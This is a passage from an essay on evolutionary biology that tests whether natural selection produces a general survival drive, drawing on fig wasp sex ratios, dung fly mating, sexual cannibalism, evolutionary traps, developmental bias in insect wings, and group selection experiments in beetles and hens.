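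The gap between predicted and observed sex ratios has persisted. *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems* (Greeff and Kjellberg, 2022) brought together 36 data sets on 25 species. The share of sons almost always rose with the number of mothers in a fig. But 16 of 24 species produced a smaller share of sons than predicted with two mothers, and 17 of 20 did with three. The average shortfall was 1.5 percentage points with two mothers and 4.3 with three. Possible causes include deaths among the young before they are counted, which often exceed ten per cent, and a second species entering the fig unnoticed.

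Greeff and Kjellberg also calculated how much departures from the best sex ratio matter. In a population of moderately inbred wasps whose broods are all half sons, a mother alone in a fig who cuts the share to ten per cent gains 80 per cent in fitness. Once the bias towards daughters has evolved, fine adjustment adds far less. If two mothers share a fig and the best number of sons is 45 out of 210 eggs, producing anywhere from 42 to 48 lowers fitness by at most 0.1 per cent. The best number also depends on what the other mother does, which makes it hard for selection to settle on an exact value.

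The most important finding is that mothers in several species lay most of their sons first, which researchers discovered by killing mothers at different times after they had entered a fig. Suppose a fig has room for 200 eggs and every mother starts with 20 sons. A lone mother then lays 180 daughters, so 10 per cent of the offspring are sons. Two mothers have room for only 80 daughters each, so the share of sons rises to 20 per cent without either mother counting the other or changing her behaviour. This is close to the 21 per cent that the corrected formula gives for two mothers.

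*Non-quantitative adjustment of offspring sex ratios in pollinating fig wasps* concludes that, in the five species it covers, the share of sons rises when mothers crowd together only because they get in each other's way and lay fewer eggs. Females lay mostly sons at first. Those killed after an hour had laid 66 to 70 per cent sons, compared with 14 to 21 per cent over a full lifetime.

That cannot be true of every species. In two others, researchers added a second female after cutting off her egg-laying organ or sterilising her with radiation. The fertile female laid more sons, even though the other could not reproduce. Greeff and Kjellberg estimate that about half the studied species respond in some such way, and they think selection could also have shaped the habit of laying sons first. They say it is unclear how much of the variation is adaptive.

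An optimality model can predict roughly what animals do without explaining how they do it. For example, a fig wasp that senses rivals and one that always lays sons first may produce the same brood in an ordinary fig. Their broods would differ only in an unusual fig.

### How long a dung fly mates

The biologist Geoffrey Parker began studying yellow dung flies in English pastures in the 1960s. Males wait around fresh cowpats, where females come to lay their eggs. A female often carries sperm from earlier matings, and the last male to mate with her before she lays fertilises most of her eggs. The longer he mates, the more eggs he fertilises, but each extra minute adds fewer eggs than the one before and delays his search for another female.

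Parker sterilised some males with radiation, so that the eggs they fertilised failed to hatch. He interrupted matings after different times to measure how many eggs the last male had fertilised. In the field, he found that males spent about 156 minutes in total finding a female and then guarding her while she laid.

Suppose that 15 minutes of mating fertilises 45 per cent of the eggs, 40 minutes fertilises 80 per cent and 100 minutes fertilises them all. When the 156 minutes is added to each time, the male gains 0.26 per cent of a clutch per minute in the first case, 0.41 in the second and 0.39 in the third. Of the three, he does best to leave after 40 minutes, before he has fertilised all the eggs. Parker applied the same reasoning to the curve he had measured and predicted a mating time of 41 minutes. The observed average was about 36.

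Parker's prediction was within five minutes of the observed mating time. This is a good fit, and he had not used the observed times to obtain the prediction. The five-minute gap may mean that the model left something out. In 1994 Parker and Leigh Simmons extended the approach to males of different sizes. Large males transfer sperm faster, so they should stop sooner, and they do.

The test supports the claim that selection has shaped mating time in this fly, but not that the fly calculates anything or has a general drive to reproduce. The fly would produce the same result if it simply stopped mating when some internal signal reached a certain level.

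### Animals that die for their young

Female Australian redback spiders are far larger than the males and often eat them. During mating, the male somersaults so that his abdomen rests against the female's mouthparts. In *Sexual selection for male sacrifice in the Australian redback spider* (1996), Maydianne Andrade tested whether males benefit from being eaten. Females ate their mates in about 65 per cent of matings in the field. The males they ate mated for roughly twice as long as the survivors and fertilised more of the eggs. A female that had eaten her first mate was also more likely to reject the next male.

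The male gives up little by being eaten. Later fieldwork by Andrade suggested that fewer than one male in five ever reaches a female. If a survivor had a one-in-five chance of finding each further mate, he could expect an average of a quarter of a mating more (0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 and so on). Selection therefore favours being eaten if it raises his success with the present female by more than a quarter, and Andrade's results suggest that it does.

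Even so, selection has led these males to protect themselves until about the point when survival stops helping them reproduce. A male has two sperm-transferring organs and does best if he uses both, which takes two matings with the same female. In 2005 Andrade and two colleagues reported that courting males constrict their abdomens, and that this helps them survive the first bites long enough to mate again.

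Behaviour differs where the payoffs differ. Female Chinese mantises also eat males, but Jonathan Lelito and William Brown found in 2006 that males approached hungry females more cautiously than well-fed ones. Hungry females are more dangerous, so these males were avoiding being eaten.

Mothers can also give up their lives, as in Gould and Lewontin's example of larvae that eat their mother from within. Hamilton's list includes the mite *Acarophenax tribolii*, in which a typical batch of about fifteen young contains one male. He mates with his sisters inside the mother and usually dies before he is born. Such a male can have high reproductive success without ever feeding, fleeing or leaving his mother's body.

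### Why self-preservation is still common

These examples show that selection can favour death, but researchers chose to study them because they were strange. Gould and Lewontin gave no estimate of how common such cases are, and nobody seems to have made a full count. Breeding once and then dying is familiar in insects, in Pacific salmon, and in male antechinuses (small Australian marsupials), which all die after a single mating season. It appears to be much rarer for an animal to actively help another kill it.

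The theory of ageing and Hamilton's rule suggest that self-preservation before breeding should be nearly universal among animals. Selection favours dying only when an animal has little breeding ahead of it or can greatly help its kin, and neither is true for most of a typical animal's life. Even a salmon that will die after spawning benefits from escaping a seal on its way upriver. Exceptions should cluster around the last chance to breed. Social insects are another exception, since a sterile worker has few or no offspring of its own to lose.

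This is good support for the third step of the survival presumption, the claim that selection favours the individual's survival, but it depends on the facts that animals take time to mature and that most cannot produce all their young at once. Selection for survival is weaker where these conditions hold less strongly.

Measurements in the wild also suggest that selection acts through more than survival. *Strength and tempo of directional selection in the wild* (Hoekstra et al., 2001) reviewed published estimates from natural populations and found that selection through mating success appeared stronger than selection through survival. The difference was clear over months and years but not over days. These averages don't show how strongly selection favours fleeing a particular predator, but they are a reason not to treat survival as a stand-in for fitness.

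### Responses that misfire

The fourth step of the presumption is that selection produces a general drive. If animals had one, it should often protect them from dangers that are new to their species. Human activity has created many such dangers, so biologists can observe whether it does.

In *Beetles on the Bottle* (1983), Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described males of the large jewel beetle *Julodimorpha bakewelli* trying to mate with discarded beer bottles beside a road in Western Australia. The females are brown, with a dimpled surface that reflects light. The bottles were a similar colour and had a band of small glass bumps near the base. When Gwynne and Rentz put four bottles on open ground, beetles mounted two of them within half an hour. Males did not leave unless someone removed them. A wine bottle of a different shade, without the bumps, attracted none.

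Ants attacked one of the males as he tried to mate with a bottle, biting the soft parts of his body, but he stayed on it. A few roadside observations cannot establish how many males die this way, but they do show that males search for mates by colour, shine and texture. These cues once identified females well enough, so there was no selection for males that could tell a female from a bottle.

An evolutionary trap occurs when people change an animal's surroundings so that a cue that used to lead it to good results now leads it to harm. Martin Schlaepfer, Michael Runge and Paul Sherman set out the idea in 2002. In Hungary, György Kriska, Gábor Horváth and Sándor Andrikovics (1998) found that mayflies lay their eggs on dry asphalt, where the eggs die. Mayflies find water by the horizontally polarised light it reflects, and dark asphalt reflects light in the same way.

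The sex-ratio studies contain milder cases. *Ceratosolen galili*, a fig wasp, adjusts its share of sons when females of another species, *C. arabicus*, are in the fig, even though their sons don't compete with its own. When researchers moved *C. fusciceps* females to a second fig, which these females never do naturally, they began again with mostly sons. *Kradibia tentacularis*, which does move between figs, also does this. Greeff and Kjellberg describe its ability as an exaptation rather than an adaptation to laying in several figs, because a species that never moves has the same ability.

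These mistakes all concern mating and laying eggs, but marine iguanas on the Galápagos Islands provide a test of behaviour that directly affects survival. They lived almost without predators for millions of years, until people brought dogs and cats to some islands about 150 years ago. In 2007 Thomas Rödl and colleagues approached and chased iguanas that had not met these predators. At first the animals had no hormonal stress response. The response returned quickly with experience, and they began to flee sooner, but they still let a threat come about ten times too close for them to escape a dog or a cat.

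The iguanas have working legs, stress hormones and some capacity to learn, but they do not protect themselves adequately. Their ancestors' wariness apparently weakened when they had nothing to fear. An animal with a general drive to stay alive should have fled once it had learned that the pursuer was dangerous. However, the chases may have been too harmless to teach that lesson, because the researchers did not hurt the animals. An iguana that survived an encounter with a real dog might change its behaviour more.

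Other animals cope better with new dangers. Pierre Legagneux and Simon Ducatez (2013) drove along French roads and measured how close the car came before birds on the road flew off. Birds took off earlier on roads with higher speed limits, whatever the speed of the researchers' own car. The birds had apparently adjusted to the usual danger of each road, although cars are too recent for birds to have evolved a specific defence against them. Learning is the most likely explanation, though cars on faster roads might also have killed the birds that reacted slowly.

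Many animals also flee from people, vehicles and helicopters even when nobody intends to harm them. Alejandro Frid and Lawrence Dill argued in 2002 that animals respond to these disturbances as they would to predators. Large objects that approach quickly were worth avoiding in the past, so the response covers many threats, including some new ones. It still depends on cues such as size and speed, so a bird that avoids cars may eat a poison that smells like food.

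Animals have particular reflexes, broad alarms such as the one for fast-approaching objects, and the ability to learn from pain or fright, so dangers don't divide neatly into those an animal has a built-in response to and those it can't recognise. Together these abilities can look much like a general survival drive in the places where the animals evolved. Evolutionary traps show that this protection has gaps, and that the gaps depend on which cues were reliable for the animals' ancestors. They don't show how large the gaps are overall, because biologists notice the failures and rarely publish cases in which an animal wasn't fooled.

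### Testing adaptationism on a whole sample

A similar bias affects the successes. Researchers choose wasps because they can count the sons and daughters, the mother controls the sex of each egg, and the theory makes exact predictions. According to Pannebakker and colleagues, biologists may understand how selection should shape sex allocation better than how it should shape any other trait.

The evidence on sex ratios is much less clear in birds and mammals. *Sex Allocation Theory for Vertebrates* (2007) criticises researchers for usually basing their tests on verbal arguments. Whether to expect a biased sex ratio in a population can depend on life-history details that are hard to measure, and several causes may act at once. Female song sparrows, which researchers have followed in unusual detail, show no sign of adjusting the sex of their young.

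Selective publication can also make optimality models look more successful than they are. Suppose half of all traits match an optimality model, and researchers publish 90 per cent of the matches but only 30 per cent of the failures. Three-quarters of the published tests will be successes. Someone who counted them would conclude that selection usually produces the predicted behaviour, when it did so only half the time.

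Orzack and Sober's test would replace such impressions with a count of the traits that a selection-only model predicts accurately. For each trait, the model would have to predict a number that individuals match, not just the right direction or the right average. The share of successes in a large sample of traits would show how much selection alone explains.

By this standard, many celebrated cases are doubtful. The dung flies' average mating time is within five minutes of the prediction, but mating time varies with male size, so a model of the average male is not enough. The fig wasps' bias towards daughters clearly reflects selection, yet when three mothers lay in the same fig, the number of sons differs reliably from the prediction. Defenders can reply that the standard is too strict, because a model that predicts mating time to within 12 per cent captures something true about the fly,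 and counting it as a failure discards that information.

The proposal has other difficulties:

1. *Choosing the sample.* A fair sample needs a list of traits, and the example of the chin shows how hard it is to draw one up. A biologist might count a wasp's sex ratio as one trait, or count separately the order in which she lays, the size of her brood and her response to rivals. Splitting well-adapted organs into many parts would raise the score for adaptationism.

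2. *Deciding when a model has failed.* Parker could have added male size to his model to improve the fit, as he and Simmons later did. If researchers may keep revising, few models will fail. If they may not, a trait may fail only because the first model was crude. A fair test would have to fix the number of revisions in advance.

3. *Giving rival explanations the same chance.* Brandon and Rausher's objection applies to the wasps. Where the sons-first habit and an evolved response to rivals predict nearly the same brood, a good fit cannot decide between them.

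4. *The work involved.* Decades of research on a few families of wasps have not settled how much of one trait is adaptive. A sample of several hundred traits at that level of detail would take a very large number of biologists.

Orzack and Sober replied to Brandon and Rausher in 1996, defending the test as a way to judge whether selection alone is a sufficient explanation. But no one appears to have applied it to a representative sample. Orzack's own work on *Nasonia* tested one trait in one species.

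*The Strength of Phenotypic Selection in Natural Populations* (Kingsolver et al., 2001) compiled more than 2,500 estimates of selection from 63 studies of 62 species. Strong selection in one direction was uncommon. If most traits were near an optimum, selection should often act against individuals on either side of the average, but the survey found this no more often than selection against individuals near the average. The evidence is weak, since most of the studies had fewer than 135 animals or plants, too few to detect selection of the usual strength. More than 80 per cent of the estimates were for the size or shape of bodies and very few were for behaviour, so the survey could not show how selection usually acts on animals' responses to danger.

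## Evidence from development about which variants can arise

Field studies can show that an animal comes close to the best of its options, but they usually assume what those options are. Parker assumed that a dung fly could stop mating after any number of minutes, and Hamilton assumed that a wasp could lay any mixture of sons and daughters. For other traits, selection may have fewer variants to act on. Mutations change DNA without regard to what would be useful, but development turns those changes into some kinds of body more readily than others. Biologists call this developmental bias. Gould and Lewontin emphasized it in 1979 but had few measurements. Biologists have since made many, mostly on insect wings.

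### How to measure developmental bias

The variation in a wild population is a poor guide to what development can produce, because selection has already removed some of the variants. To observe new variants before selection removes them, biologists usually split an inbred strain into many separate lines and breed each line from a few individuals for many generations. Drift overwhelms weak selection in such small lines, so mutations accumulate almost regardless of their effects and the lines gradually diverge. The variance that mutation adds to a trait in each generation is called its mutational variance.

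Suppose mutations make the position of one wing vein vary among the lines with a standard deviation of 3 units along the wing and 1 unit across it. The variances are 9 and 1, so mutation produces nine times as much variance along the wing. If this bias influences the direction of evolution, species should also differ mostly along the wing. If only the needs of each species matter, there is no obvious reason for species to differ in the same direction as the mutants.

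The theory of drift predicts how fast species should diverge in a trait that is not under selection. A larger population produces more new mutations in each generation, but each one has a smaller chance, 1/(2*N*), of becoming fixed. These effects cancel, so the variance among species grows by twice the mutational variance per generation, whatever the population size. If a trait diverges much more slowly than this, selection has probably kept it roughly the same.

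### Forty million years of fly wings

Houle, Bolstad and colleagues (2017), in *Mutation predicts 40 million years of fly wing evolution*, made this comparison with more than 50,000 wings. They recorded 12 points where veins meet on each wing, which gave them one measure of size and 20 of shape. About 12,000 wings came from lines of the laboratory fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*, that had accumulated new mutations. Another 17,000 came from one population in Florida, and 21,000 came from 117 kinds of fly, nearly all in the fruit fly family, whose members have been diverging for about 40 million years.

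The directions in which mutations changed the wings most were also the directions in which species differed most. On a logarithmic scale, mutational variance explained 92 per cent of the variation in divergence across directions when flies carried the new mutations in two copies, and 67 per cent when they carried them in one. A direction with ten times the mutational variance had about ten times the divergence in the two-copy case and about six times in the one-copy case.

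These figures describe how far species have spread in each direction, but they do not give the wing shape of any one species.

Fly wings evolved in the directions where mutations were plentiful, but the slowness of the change counts against the explanation that the flies lacked mutations in other directions. Mutation produces as much variance in 187 generations as evolution has produced among species in a million years, or about ten million fly generations. Drift alone would have made the species diverge more than 10,000 times as fast. In laboratory breeding experiments, wing shape has changed by several standard deviations within tens of generations, whereas in nature it changed by an average of 0.7 of a standard deviation per million years. Even in the directions where mutations are scarcest, the flies had far more variation than this evolution required.

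Houle and colleagues considered two possible explanations. One is that most mutations that alter the wing also do harm elsewhere in the body, which would make the usable variation much smaller than the measured variation. But the match would then hold only if the share of harmful mutations were about the same in every direction, which they thought implausible.

Alternatively, selection may have shaped the bias. If changes in one direction did little harm for millions of years while changes in another were harmful, genes that made growth less variable in the harmful direction would have had an advantage. Mutations would then mostly alter wings in the harmless direction, and species would differ mostly in that direction too, but selection would have caused both patterns. Theorists disagree about how often this can happen, because selection for less variable growth is weak when it acts only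 through occasional new mutations.

### Longer spans and rival explanations

Rohner and Berger (2023), in *Developmental bias predicts 60 million years of wing shape evolution*, measured the bias without breeding mutants. A fly's left and right wings share the same genes and surroundings, so differences between them come from accidents of growth. Rohner and Berger measured both wings of 87 male black scavenger flies (*Sepsis punctum*). The directions in which left and right differed most explained 77 per cent of the variation in how far 36 species and subspecies of the same family had diverged. They also explained 76 per cent of the pattern of mutations in fruit flies, although the two families separated about 64 million years ago. The match with the differences among fruit fly species was weaker, at 38 per cent.

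If development restricts evolution, it should restrict recent changes at least as much as ancient ones, because populations have had less time to overcome the restriction. Populations of *S. punctum* at different latitudes have evolved different relative wing widths, apparently as an adaptation to climate. Only 14 per cent of the variation caused by chance differences in growth lay in the direction of that change, compared with about 5 per cent for a random direction. Relative wing width thus seems to have evolved fairly freely.

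In *Macroevolution along developmental lines of least resistance in fly wings*, Rohner and Berger (2025) extended their comparison to more than 900 species in 43 families, using photographs and drawings from the taxonomic literature. They report that the match holds over 185 million years. The correlation was 0.89 for mutations (79 per cent of the variation) and 0.87 for left-right differences (76 per cent).

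Rohner and Berger also tested whether hidden harm makes most wing mutations useless. If it did, inbred lines with different wings should also differ in health. Across 71 lines of *S. punctum*, wing shape had no detectable relationship with lifespan, growth rate, body size, early reproduction or the survival of the young, though the experiment could have missed a subtle one. Wings had also not evolved faster on branches of the family tree where they changed in directions in which development varies easily. They therefore lean towards selection as the common cause, particularly selection for wing shapes that suit wing size. Matching shape to size cannot be the whole answer, because a strong match remained after they removed the effect of size (0.82 for mutations and 0.79 for left-right differences).

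Cai (2026) makes a simpler proposal in *Persistent selection on size explains micro- and macroevolutionary alignments in fly wings*. Cai simulated 20 populations of 500 individuals for 20,000 generations, using the pattern of mutations that Houle and colleagues measured and applying selection only to wing size. Because one mutation usually alters several features of a wing, selection against the wrong size also removed many mutations that affected shape. The simulated populations showed the same match between mutation and divergence, and strong selection on size slowed the divergence of shape about a hundredfold. In the real flies, the ratio of heritable variation to mutational variance is lowest for size among the 25 wing traits, at about a fifth of the typical shape trait's, as selection on size would produce. The simulated slowdown is still far short of the more than ten-thousandfold one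 in nature, and although the simulation shows that selection on size can produce the match, it doesn't establish that this happened in nature.

*Variation in mutational (co)variances* cites a second match of this kind, for the size of nematode worm embryos over 100 million years, but cautions that each study effectively measured mutations in a single population of one species. No model can repair this weakness in the data, and mutational effects can differ even within a population. *Why are we all not ten feet tall (or point masses)?* discusses an experiment by King and McGuigan on inbred strains of another fruit fly, *Drosophila serrata*, all from the same wild population near Brisbane. New mutations tended to shrink the wings in three of the four strains they analysed, and the tendency was stronger in the two large strains than in the smallest. If the average effect of new mutations depends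 this much on the genes a strain starts with, a match lasting 185 million years is hard to explain as a fixed property of how flies grow.

*Morphological constraints in hymenopteran forewings limit flight efficiency optimization* compares the forewings of wasps, bees and their relatives with a range of theoretically possible shapes. The real wings occupy only part of that range, and are neither the most efficient shapes for flight nor poor ones. The study attributes these limits to development and, to a lesser extent, ancestry, acting alongside function. A defender of optimality models could answer that wings have other jobs, such as folding to fit inside a nest.

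### Butterfly eyespots

Unlike comparisons between species, a breeding experiment can show whether a trait stayed the same despite selection for a change, because the experimenter chooses which animals breed. The African butterfly *Bicyclus anynana* has eyespots along the edges of its wings, each with a white centre, a black disc and a gold ring. Prudic, Stoehr and colleagues found in *Eyespots deflect predator attack increasing fitness* (2015) that praying mantises strike at the large spots on the hindwings, and that butterflies with such spots survive and reproduce better as a result.

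The spots on one butterfly tend to resemble one another. In *Modularity, individuality, and evo-devo in butterfly wings*, Beldade, Koops and Brakefield (2002) tested whether such developmentally linked features can still evolve independently. They bred some lines of butterflies for a large front spot and a small rear spot on the upper side of the forewing, and other lines for the reverse. The sizes of the two spots diverged easily, and within ten generations the lines had combinations that no butterfly in the starting population had. The sizes of the hindwing spots also diverged, although the team had not selected for them.

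Allen, Beldade and colleagues (2008), in *Differences in the selection response of serially repeated color pattern characters*, then did the same with colour, choosing butterflies by how much of each spot was black. They had reason to expect a similar result, because before selection the correlation between the two target spots was 0.42 for colour and 0.52 for size, and the genetic correlations were also close (0.68 and 0.58, each with a sizeable margin of error). They kept two lines for each direction of selection, and in every generation they typically measured around 200 females per line and bred from about 40.

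The table gives the rates of response over ten generations. A rate of 0.3 means the population average moved 0.3 units for each unit by which the chosen females differed from the average.

| Trait | Both spots selected in the same direction | Spots selected in opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.29 to 0.37 | 0.20 to 0.44 |
| Colour | 0.10 to 0.19 | 0.00 to 0.04 |

Selection could make both spots on the butterflies blacker or both more golden, but it could not make one blacker and the other more golden. Some of the rates of change under selection in opposite directions did not differ significantly from zero. The starting population included butterflies with one fairly black spot and one fairly gold one, but this difference was evidently not heritable and came from chance events during growth.

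Allen and colleagues explain the contrast by how a spot forms. A small group of cells at the centre of each future spot releases a chemical signal that weakens as it spreads. Each centre produces its own signal, and the strength of that signal largely determines the size of the spot. The colours depend on how strong the signal must be before the surrounding cells make black pigment instead of gold. If that threshold is the same across the whole wing, changing it changes the colours of every spot.

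They tested this by pricking the wings of pupae where no spot normally grows, which makes a spot form there. These spots were blacker in the lines selected for black than in the lines selected for gold, so selection had changed the response of wing tissue it had never targeted.

The difference may instead have arisen because the two traits had different histories of natural selection, or because the stock lacked a rare gene variant that would have let the spots' colours evolve separately. Ten generations in one laboratory stock cannot show that a change is impossible. But the pattern across the genus agrees with the experiment. *Bicyclus* species often have spots of very different sizes on one wing, while the balance of black and gold differs between species but hardly at all between spots on the same wing.

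One genus did eventually evolve past the limit. In 2020 Oskar Brattström and colleagues surveyed the wider group of butterflies to which *Bicyclus* belongs and found that *Heteropsis* has spots of different colour balance on the same wing. Experiments on its pupae showed that different regions of the wing had evolved different responses to the signal. A developmental limit can therefore hold in many species for a long time and still disappear in one lineage.

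### The spotted hyena

Developmental explanations can be as glib as adaptive ones. Gould considered the genitals of female spotted hyenas a spandrel, and experimenters later tested part of his explanation.

The female spotted hyena has a long, penis-like clitoris through which she mates and gives birth. *Female Genital Variation Far Exceeds That of Male Genitalia* notes that the other three hyena species lack this anatomy, and that the spotted hyena's ovaries contain tissue that produces androgens, the hormones that masculinise male mammals. Hans Kruuk, who studied hyenas in the Serengeti, suggested in 1972 that the organ evolved for the greeting ceremony, in which two hyenas inspect each other's erect genitals.

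Gould replied in 1981 that spotted hyenas began using the females' masculinised genitals in greeting only after the trait had arisen. Female spotted hyenas are larger than males and dominate them. He proposed that selection had favoured large, aggressive females, that high androgen levels had made them so, and that the same hormones masculinised female fetuses as a side effect. His evidence was a 1979 study that found androgen levels in females as high as those in males.

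On this account, a female fetus that androgens cannot affect should grow an ordinary clitoris. In 1998 Christine Drea and colleagues reported giving pregnant hyenas drugs that block the action of androgens. Their daughters still had a long clitoris with a canal running through it, though it was shorter and thicker than usual and had a wider opening. The sons' genitals became more like those of females. These changes show that the drugs reached the fetuses, though the treatment may have started too late or blocked the hormones incompletely. Androgens evidently affect the organ's shape, but they do not appear to cause it to form.

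Gould's explanation also requires a link between hormones in the womb and aggression, and the evidence for this part is better. In 2006 Stephanie Dloniak and colleagues reported that high-ranking wild females had more androgens late in pregnancy than low-ranking ones, and that cubs whose mothers had high levels were more aggressive.

The organ also makes birth dangerous. In captivity, around 60 per cent of first-time mothers' cubs died during birth, many by suffocating in the narrow canal. Such a harmful by-product persists only if it comes with a large benefit or if development cannot produce the benefit without it. Anyone who calls the organ a by-product therefore has to show, as Allen and colleagues tried to do for spot colours, that selection could not easily separate it from the trait it accompanies. The drug experiments make that harder to claim, because they suggest that high androgen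 levels and the organ's basic structure have at least partly separate causes.

### What an organism inherits

A hyena cub inherits genes from its mother and, in a broader sense, the conditions her body supplies. Her hormones, which depend partly on her rank, reach the cub in the womb and seem to affect its behavior.

Developmental systems theory generalises the point. In *The Ontogeny of Information* (1985), the psychologist and philosopher Susan Oyama attacked the idea that genes contain a plan of the body that growth merely carries out. She argued that the information guiding development arises during development, as genes, cells and surroundings act on one another. In 1994 the philosopher Paul Griffiths and the psychologist Russell Gray applied this view to evolution. They argued that organisms inherit a whole set of developmental resources, including genes, the chemistry of the egg, parental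 care, nests and ordinary features of the habitat, and that evolution changes the life cycle these resources rebuild each generation. They left out one-off influences, such as the accident behind a particular scar, because only resources that recur across generations can explain a trait that recurs.

Experiments by the psychologist Gilbert Gottlieb show that an unnoticed resource can matter to survival. Newly hatched mallard ducklings approach a mallard mother's call rather than a chicken's, even if they have never heard either. Gottlieb muted some embryos shortly before hatching and kept them apart from others, and these ducklings no longer reliably preferred the mallard call. They had needed to hear their own or their siblings' voices while still in the egg. Their genes had not changed, but a behaviour that normally keeps ducklings close to their mother had failed to develop properly.

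Critics of the theory agree that every trait needs both genes and an environment, but argue that genes still have a special role. Cells copy genes accurately, genes can vary almost without limit, and the copies last long enough for small improvements to accumulate, as Williams argued using the example of Socrates. Nest sites and maternal hormone levels rarely have all three properties. This is a strong objection to the claim that genes are merely one resource among many in explaining complex adaptations. It does not affect the duckling result, which concerns what an animal with given genes will do.

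Organisms also alter the surroundings that later act on them, a process that biologists call niche construction. Lewontin described it in the 1980s with two pairs of equations. In the conventional picture, the organism *O* changes in response to itself and the environment *E*, while the environment changes on its own:

d*O*/d*t* = *f*(*O*, *E*), d*E*/d*t* = *g*(*E*).

Lewontin argued that the second equation should be d*E*/d*t* = *g*(*O*, *E*), since organisms also change their environment. For example, people who kept cattle made milk a regular food, and selection then favoured adults who could digest it. The feedback can also weaken selection. If a species digs good burrows, individuals that are slow to flee may survive about as well as quick ones, so a forecaster who knew only that foxes lived nearby would overestimate how strongly selection favoured fleeing quickly.

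### The argument over an extended synthesis

*Does evolutionary theory need a rethink?*, published in *Nature* in 2014, presents opposing answers from Kevin Laland and co-authors and from Wray, Hoekstra and co-authors. Laland's group wanted an "extended evolutionary synthesis" that would treat four processes as causes of evolution: developmental bias, niche construction, inheritance by routes other than genes, and plasticity, the capacity of one set of genes to produce different forms in different conditions. They argued that standard theory treats these processes only as results.

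The best example of developmental bias from Laland's group is a set of more than 1,000 centipede species that all have an odd number of leg-bearing segments because of how the segments form. A forecaster who ignored development would expect even numbers about half the time. The group also cites the cichlid fishes of Lake Malawi and Lake Tanganyika, which separately evolved the same unusual shapes, such as fleshy lips and protruding foreheads. They thought this would be an extraordinary coincidence if selection alone were responsible. It would be less surprising if the two lakes offered the same ways of making a living, so showing bias here would require measuring which shapes cichlid development produces most readily.

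Laland's group argued that plasticity often produces a trait before genes evolve to stabilise it. A fish that feeds on the lake bottom, for example, may grow a different jaw from one that feeds in open water. If a population switches to one of these diets and keeps to it, selection can favour genes that produce the useful jaw more reliably, until it develops regardless of what the fish eats.

Gregory Wray, Hopi Hoekstra and their co-authors answered that they studied all four processes themselves and that existing theory had room for them. Darwin had already described, in his last book in 1881, how earthworms adapt to soil that they have altered. Wray and his co-authors noted that biologists had documented few cases outside the laboratory in which plasticity came first, and that a lack of evidence made the role of developmental bias hard to judge. They wrote that heritable differences in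 traits, especially those that bring an advantage, were what ultimately mattered.

The fly-wing studies have since supplied much of the missing evidence on bias, but they have not settled the argument. If past selection shaped the bias, Wray's group can correctly call it a result of ordinary evolution, and Laland's group can correctly say that it now influences what evolves next. Much of the disagreement is about which processes count as causes. Forecasters can leave that question open because they need to know the bias either way.

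### Predicting behaviour from how it develops

The eyespots raise the question, for any supposed survival drive, of whether an animal's responses to different dangers can evolve separately. If the responses develop independently, as the sizes of the spots do, selection by snakes will produce a fear of snakes and little else. If they share a mechanism, as the colours do, selection by snakes may make the animal warier of everything, and a general drive could spread even though only one danger had mattered. Developmental bias can therefore make the fourth step of the survival presumption either more or less likely.

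In fishing spiders, selection for gathering food may have produced a voracity so general that it interferes with reproduction. In 1997 Göran Arnqvist and Stefan Henriksson proposed that females sometimes kill males before mating, and so risk going unmated, because selection favours voracious young females and the voracity persists into adulthood. Later tests have given mixed support.

Experiments on monkeys show that selection and development together shape fear. In the 1980s, Susan Mineka, Michael Cook and their colleagues found that rhesus monkeys reared in the laboratory had little fear of snakes, unlike monkeys from the wild, but quickly became afraid after watching other monkeys react to snakes with fear. Cook and Mineka then edited videotapes so that the frightened monkey seemed to be reacting either to toy snakes or to flowers. Monkeys who watched the snake version learned to fear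 toy snakes, but those who watched the flower version did not learn to fear flowers.

Monkeys evidently learn some fears more easily than others, and selection by snakes may well have produced this bias. But whether a monkey feared snakes still depended on what it saw when young. Someone who knew the species' whole evolutionary history, but not how a particular monkey had grown up, could not have predicted whether it would run from a snake. The same would hold for anything else whose behaviour depends partly on how it developed, including an AI model shaped by training.

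No one appears to have measured how new mutations affect responses to danger, as Houle and colleagues did for wings. Fruit flies would be suitable, since they jump or run when a shadow passes overhead. A researcher could let mutations accumulate in many lines, then measure how each line responds to shadows, sudden air currents, heat and the smell of a parasitic wasp. If mutations that made flies bolder towards one danger usually made them bolder towards the rest, selection on any of these responses would tend to change them all. If mutations affected each response separately, evolving a general drive would require selection from many dangers at once.

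## Selection experiments on groups

An animal that lives in a group may face its worst danger from its neighbours, and one animal may survive at another's expense. This complicates the third step of the survival presumption, the claim that selection favours the survival of the individual carrying a trait. To find out whose survival selection favours, researchers have run experiments in which they chose which groups, rather than which individual animals, would breed.

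### Flour beetles

In *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium* (1976), Michael Wade defined group selection as genetic change caused by some populations dying out or multiplying more than others. In experiments he described more fully in 1977, he founded each colony of flour beetles with 16 adults and counted the adults 37 days later. In one set of 48 colonies, he took as many new groups of 16 as he could from the most populous colony, then from the next, until he had 48 again. In another set, he began with the least populous. In a third, every colony founded exactly one successor, so no colony could outbreed another and only differences between individuals mattered.

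*The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* reports that after nine rounds of selection, colonies selected for large size averaged 178 adults and those selected for small size averaged 20. In their review of such experiments, *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014) point out that selection among individuals alone reduced the number of adults.

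Cannibalism is a likely reason. Flour beetles eat one another's eggs and pupae, which feeds the eater but shrinks the colony. Selection within a colony can therefore favour cannibals while selection among colonies opposes them. In ProSocial World's *When the Strong Outbreed the Weak* (2016), William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, describes a similar result from his doctoral work. When he selected beetles for survival in a group on very little food, they evolved to grow fast, pupate first and eat the slower pupae.

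Wade's selection among beetle colonies was severe. A colony of 178 beetles can found eleven new ones, so four or five such colonies could supply the whole next round. Conditions in a granary need not favour large colonies so strongly. The experiment showed that colonies differed heritably in size and that selection on those differences could make colonies larger or smaller.

### Muir's hens

Hens that share a cage often peck one another, sometimes to death, and farmers trim their beaks to limit the damage. Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, reported an attempt to breed the problem out. Starting in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns, he housed the daughters of each cock together and bred from or rejected the whole family based on how the cage performed.

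| Selected line, in shared cages | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens dying within the year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived in the year | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per living hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Most of the gain in survival came by the third generation. In the sixth, mortality was about the same as the 9.1 per cent among unselected hens living one to a cage.

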